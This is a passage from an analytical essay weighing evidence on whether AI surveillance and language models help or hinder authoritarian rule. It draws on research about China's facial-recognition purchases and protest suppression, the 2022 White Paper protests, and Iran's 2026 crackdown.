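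The two findings are compatible. Qin and her colleagues show that people under a dictatorship will reveal a lot when the censors allow it, particularly about local events and local officials, and Yang shows that the information gets worse as censorship tightens. Neither shows that rulers can learn from social media how people feel about them, which is the most dangerous subject to be honest about.

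Flooding social media with pro-government stories, one of the methods Kendall-Taylor describes, makes it even harder for a government to tell what the public believes. Farrell and colleagues warn that governments that fill their own public debate with disinformation can divide the opposition more easily, but their leaders may come to think that citizens like policies they actually hate.

### Language models

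"Spirals of Delusion" appeared three months before ChatGPT, and some of its remarks about the limits of AI are out of date. Farrell and colleagues wrote that machine learning might "someday" allow fully self-driving cars, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. They also thought that an algorithm's success often depended on human engineers carrying lessons from one application to another, but a single language model can now write software, translate documents and prove theorems.

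The feedback argument does not depend on those limits. A far more capable program would still overestimate a harvest if every province sent it inflated figures and it had no other information. It could more easily detect that the figures conflict with satellite images or grain prices, provided that someone supplies that data and wants to hear the answer. Greater ability may also reduce the problem that Yang identified, because the training data of a language model trained on much of the open internet already includes a lot of uncensored criticism.

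Censorship still affects what these models learn. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, the government-backed alternative to Wikipedia, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia has 1.3 million. When users asked why Mao Zedong was a great leader, ChatGPT praised him more in Chinese than in English.

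*Inside the Black Box* (2026), a news report, describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* led by Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan. The study found that Chinese chatbots routinely suppress or falsify answers on politically sensitive topics, even when the user writes in English. An official who relied on one to understand a protest might get the party line, much as Farrell and his co-authors predicted. But the study covers chatbots for the public, and a ministry could use a version without the restrictions.

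Farrell's recent work focuses on what happens when officials use such systems. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a 2026 newsletter post, he introduces a paper he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They criticise the idea that a bureaucracy exists mainly to carry out the leader's orders and that AI will soon carry them out perfectly. Farrell thinks this idea helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US government. If it were correct, AI would serve the Chinese Communist Party just as well.

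Farrell and Shalizi expect the results to be messier. If leaders in Beijing ask a language model to assess their subordinates, officials whose careers are at stake will try to influence the documents it reads. Language models also handle common patterns better than rare ones, so a summary of thousands of reports might leave out the one unexpected warning. But Farrell and Shalizi accept that the technology might strengthen leaders' control over their officials, and they decline to predict which effect will be stronger. In 2022, Farrell and his co-authors predicted that the loop would end in "unrest and instability".

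### Why a deluded dictator is everyone's problem

Farrell and colleagues think democracies should not welcome their rivals' mistakes. They warn that China's treatment of the Uyghurs could become far worse, and that software that amplifies nationalist beliefs could strengthen factions that want to conquer territory.

They also oppose the United States sabotaging a dictatorship by corrupting its administrative data or planting false stories on its social media, because the false beliefs might spread back to democracies and no one could predict what a badly misinformed government would do. They don't want a race for dominance in AI either, because they fear it would intensify the rivalry between the United States and China and might contribute to a war.

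Instead they want governments to agree on international principles for regulating AI. In 2022 several Chinese agencies were proposing different rules, and Farrell and his co-authors thought that some of them recognised, at least implicitly, that AI could endanger the government itself. Negotiations might spread that awareness. Kendall-Taylor calls for American leadership and export limits, but the two approaches partly overlap. A government could restrict exports of facial recognition and still negotiate with Beijing about the risks of automated decisions.

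International principles would not make it safer for a Chinese official to report a bad harvest or a new disease. The proposal also depends on rulers seeing the danger, but by the essay's own argument, the rulers who rely most on machine learning will be the least able to see it.

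## What later evidence shows about protest and regime survival

The 2020 working paper by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright linked digital repression to fewer protests, but its index left out AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied AI directly, using records of the facial recognition that Chinese police bought between 2013 and 2019, and found that it helps the police contain unrest. There is much less evidence that AI keeps regimes in power, and it comes mainly from two crises, in China in 2022 and in Iran in 2026.

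### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and his three co-authors, all economists, searched almost three million Chinese government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, then selected those signed by police and other security agencies. In one from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, the economists used GDELT, which automatically extracts events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott.

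Police buy more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Places with the most AI therefore tend to have the most unrest, and a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes it.

To get around this problem, the economists used the weather, which police can't control but which can keep people at home or make it harder for police to deploy. They had a program search 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether those conditions had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures where the police already owned more AI.

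A one-standard-deviation increase in AI cut the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This supports Kendall-Taylor's claim that software can replace some of the people that surveillance used to require.

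The police chose how much AI to buy, so prefectures with a lot of it might differ in other ways, such as being better run. If good local government were the real cause, one would expect AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools to have an effect too, but Beraja and colleagues found no clear one. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion did not explain the result either. Some other difference could still matter, such as a larger network of informers.

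AI's reduction of unrest by a quarter applies only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather. In average weather, the main estimate implies roughly 0.15 fewer events per prefecture every three months, compared with an average of 2.4, a reduction of about 6 percent. Even this becomes statistically insignificant once the economists control for population. The estimate of a quarter is significant at the usual level in two of the four versions they report and narrowly misses that level in the other two. Facial recognition therefore seems to reduce everyday unrest less than it reduces surges, which are what a ruler who fears mass protest most needs to prevent.

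Censorship could also distort the results, because GDELT relies on news reports. But the economists found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and similar effects for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They say AI supplies part of China's coercive capacity, but do not claim that the country's stability rests mainly on it.

### Why a rising protest count proves little

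Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are less impressed by Chinese surveillance. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, they point out that public dissent in China kept rising as digital control deepened. Their figures come from the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American advocacy group Freedom House that has collected reports of protests since June 2022. Freedom House counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024 (*China Dissent Monitor 2025*).

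Protests may have increased because people had more to protest about, so a rising count does not show that surveillance fails. Many Chinese developers have run out of money and left homes unfinished, and weak consumer spending has hurt small businesses. Without surveillance, protests might have risen by, say, 80 percent instead of 44 percent. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Beraja's study provides better evidence of surveillance's effect because it compares places with more and less AI rather than relying on a national total.

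The count also depends on what researchers can find online. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign. In February, China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. So neither this fall nor the earlier rise is good evidence of whether surveillance prevents protest.

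Most of these protests do not threaten the regime. Homeowners led 36 percent of those recorded in the second quarter of 2026, often over property-management fees, and workers led another 24 percent. The central government seems to have noticed the complaints, since its urban plan for 2026 to 2030 makes regulating property managers a priority. Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect heavier censorship to destroy this kind of information.

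Heavy surveillance does not stop angry people from gathering quickly, especially when the police have no established organisation to watch. In June 2026, people in Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man accused of killing cats and dogs that he had pretended to adopt. Police detained some of them on the first day, which drew more people, and the protest lasted four days before the authorities broke it up. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests since 2024 that began with harm to one person or, as in this case, to animals.

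### Rare threats and false alarms

The police could prevent more protests if software could identify the organisers in advance. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it cannot do this reliably across a whole population. The software gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more dissidents but also flags more harmless people (false positives), while raising it misses more real threats (false negatives).

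False positives are a particular problem when real threats are rare. Suppose a program scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99 percent of both groups correctly. It will catch about ten threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless citizens. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat, so the police must either ignore most of the alarms or spend their time on people who have done nothing. Some of those people will have a reason to resent the government.

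More processing power would change this arithmetic if it made the program more accurate, contrary to Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that no amount of it can. If the program flagged only one harmless person in 10,000 and still caught the ten threats, there would be about 100 false alarms. One flagged person in eleven would be a real threat, and the police could easily question all 110.

Two weaker programs used together could have much the same effect. Suppose one reads social media posts and the other examines phone records, and each wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people. If their mistakes were unrelated, only about 100 harmless people in a million would be flagged by both. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap more than that, because both programs might learn from the same police records.

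Better software would still make mistakes. In a country of 1.4 billion people, one false alarm per 10,000 people would put 140,000 under suspicion. Some rulers will accept that. China's mass detention of Uighurs suggests that its government can tolerate a great many false positives, at least among a minority it distrusts.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they argue that the people being watched will adapt. Once the police rely on certain words or movements, dissidents can write in code or leave their phones at home, so a program that was 99.99 percent accurate one year may do much worse the next. But an organiser who avoids phones and social media will also reach fewer people, which is part of what the government wanted.

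Like Farrell, Newman and Wallace, they also argue that officials distort the information the software receives. Local authorities may hide signs of trouble if they are under orders to keep the peace, or exaggerate them if they are under orders to be vigilant.

None of this contradicts Beraja's findings. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify a known person in a controlled setting. Facial recognition may discourage people from protesting simply because they expect the police to identify them afterwards, even if it cannot predict who will protest.

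### China's retreat from zero-COVID

In 2022 the Chinese government faced a direct test of its digital controls. During the pandemic, each person's phone showed a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people received a red code and had to quarantine with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal.

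Officials also abused the system. After a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors planned to travel there to protest, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anastasopoulos and Lian count this among the system's failures because it showed the public that officials could manipulate the codes. But officials changed the codes deliberately, so Henan is an example of digital repression rather than AI error, and in the short term it gave the officials what they wanted.

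The controls did not prevent wider protest. In October 2022, banners attacking the country's "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper, in what became known as the White Paper protests. Carrozza and colleagues note that opposition to the lockdowns had been growing for months despite heavy censorship, and that some protesters directly criticised the central leadership. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

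Supporters of Kendall-Taylor's thesis can point out that the Communist Party remained in power and that the protests did not grow into a lasting movement. But the government had given in to the protesters' main demand, so surveillance alone does not explain this outcome. Anastasopoulos and Lian do not show how much surveillance contributed to the arrests.

Farrell's side can argue that a well-informed leadership would have changed the lockdown policy before people protested. That is possible, but Xi Jinping may have known that people were angry and judged the lockdowns to be worth it. The government was also under economic strain, so the protests may not have been the only reason for the change. It reversed the policy within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in "Spirals of Delusion" that authoritarian governments have no mechanism for correcting themselves. But the correction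 followed open protest, and with good surveillance the government ought to have been able to learn of the anger without it.

### Iran's cameras and guns

Iran's government expanded its surveillance after the protests of 2022, which began when a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in police custody. It installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women continued to defy it. UN News' *Iran protests* (2025) reports that UN investigators condemned the government's use of online tools and apps for repression.

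On 28 December 2025, an economic crisis set off new protests, which spread to all 31 provinces. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first called on the authorities to listen to the protesters. On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off internet, mobile phone and landline service. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint". According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), witnesses saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds.

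The exact death toll is unknown. An Iranian state foundation put it at 3,117 on 21 January. A human rights organisation that the UN investigators considered credible estimated more than 7,000 deaths, including up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the number may have exceeded 30,000. In their March report, the investigators could not determine the toll, partly because Iran had refused them entry, but they concluded that the killing was on a "staggering scale". In September they found that people had been killed in every province and that many of the abuses amounted to crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). By then the government had also executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests.

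The Islamic Republic survived the protests and then an attack from abroad. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March, and the regime was still in power in mid-September.

Iran does not clearly support either essay. Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors found that digital repression goes along with more torture and killing, and Iran fits that pattern. The communications shutdown also hid the escalating violence from people elsewhere in the country. But a shutdown does not require AI, and the government's AI cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting. Mass killing ended the protests. Iran also fits Anita Gohdes's finding that internet shutdowns tend to accompany less selective violence, whereas AI is supposed to make repression more precise.

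Farrell, Newman and Wallace could cite the size of the protests as evidence that Iran's rulers did not understand their country, but an economic crisis can bring people out even when a government knows how unhappy they are. The UN reports contain no evidence that software misled Khamenei. His response depended on whether soldiers would shoot, not on whether a program had measured public opinion correctly.

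The Chinese and Iranian regimes both survived, so their cases cannot show whether either would have fallen without AI. *AI-tocracy* cannot show this either, because every prefecture it studied was under the same national regime. The later research therefore strengthens the 2020 finding that digital tools discourage protest, but adds little support for the much less certain estimate that they make regimes less likely to collapse.

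### Countries that are becoming autocratic

Carrozza and colleagues in Oslo think the greatest danger may lie outside established dictatorships. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, and then added digital surveillance to it. A government that is only now turning autocratic has no such network, but it can buy facial recognition and "safe city" systems ready-made. The researchers report that governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are interested in such tools. They argue that AI has made it easier for governments to become more autocratic, but has not given established autocracies total control.

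Beraja's research suggests that China's demand for surveillance is helping Chinese companies develop and export the technology. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Chinese police purchases may therefore improve the products available to governments elsewhere.

The Oslo argument is plausible, particularly for a government that still has to win elections, because even a modest advantage over its opponents might keep it in power in a close election. But it would still need loyal police, and courts or journalists may still be strong enough to expose abuses. Carrozza and her colleagues do not measure how much AI has contributed to any country's turn towards autocracy. They have begun a three-year project on how democracies and civil society can respond.
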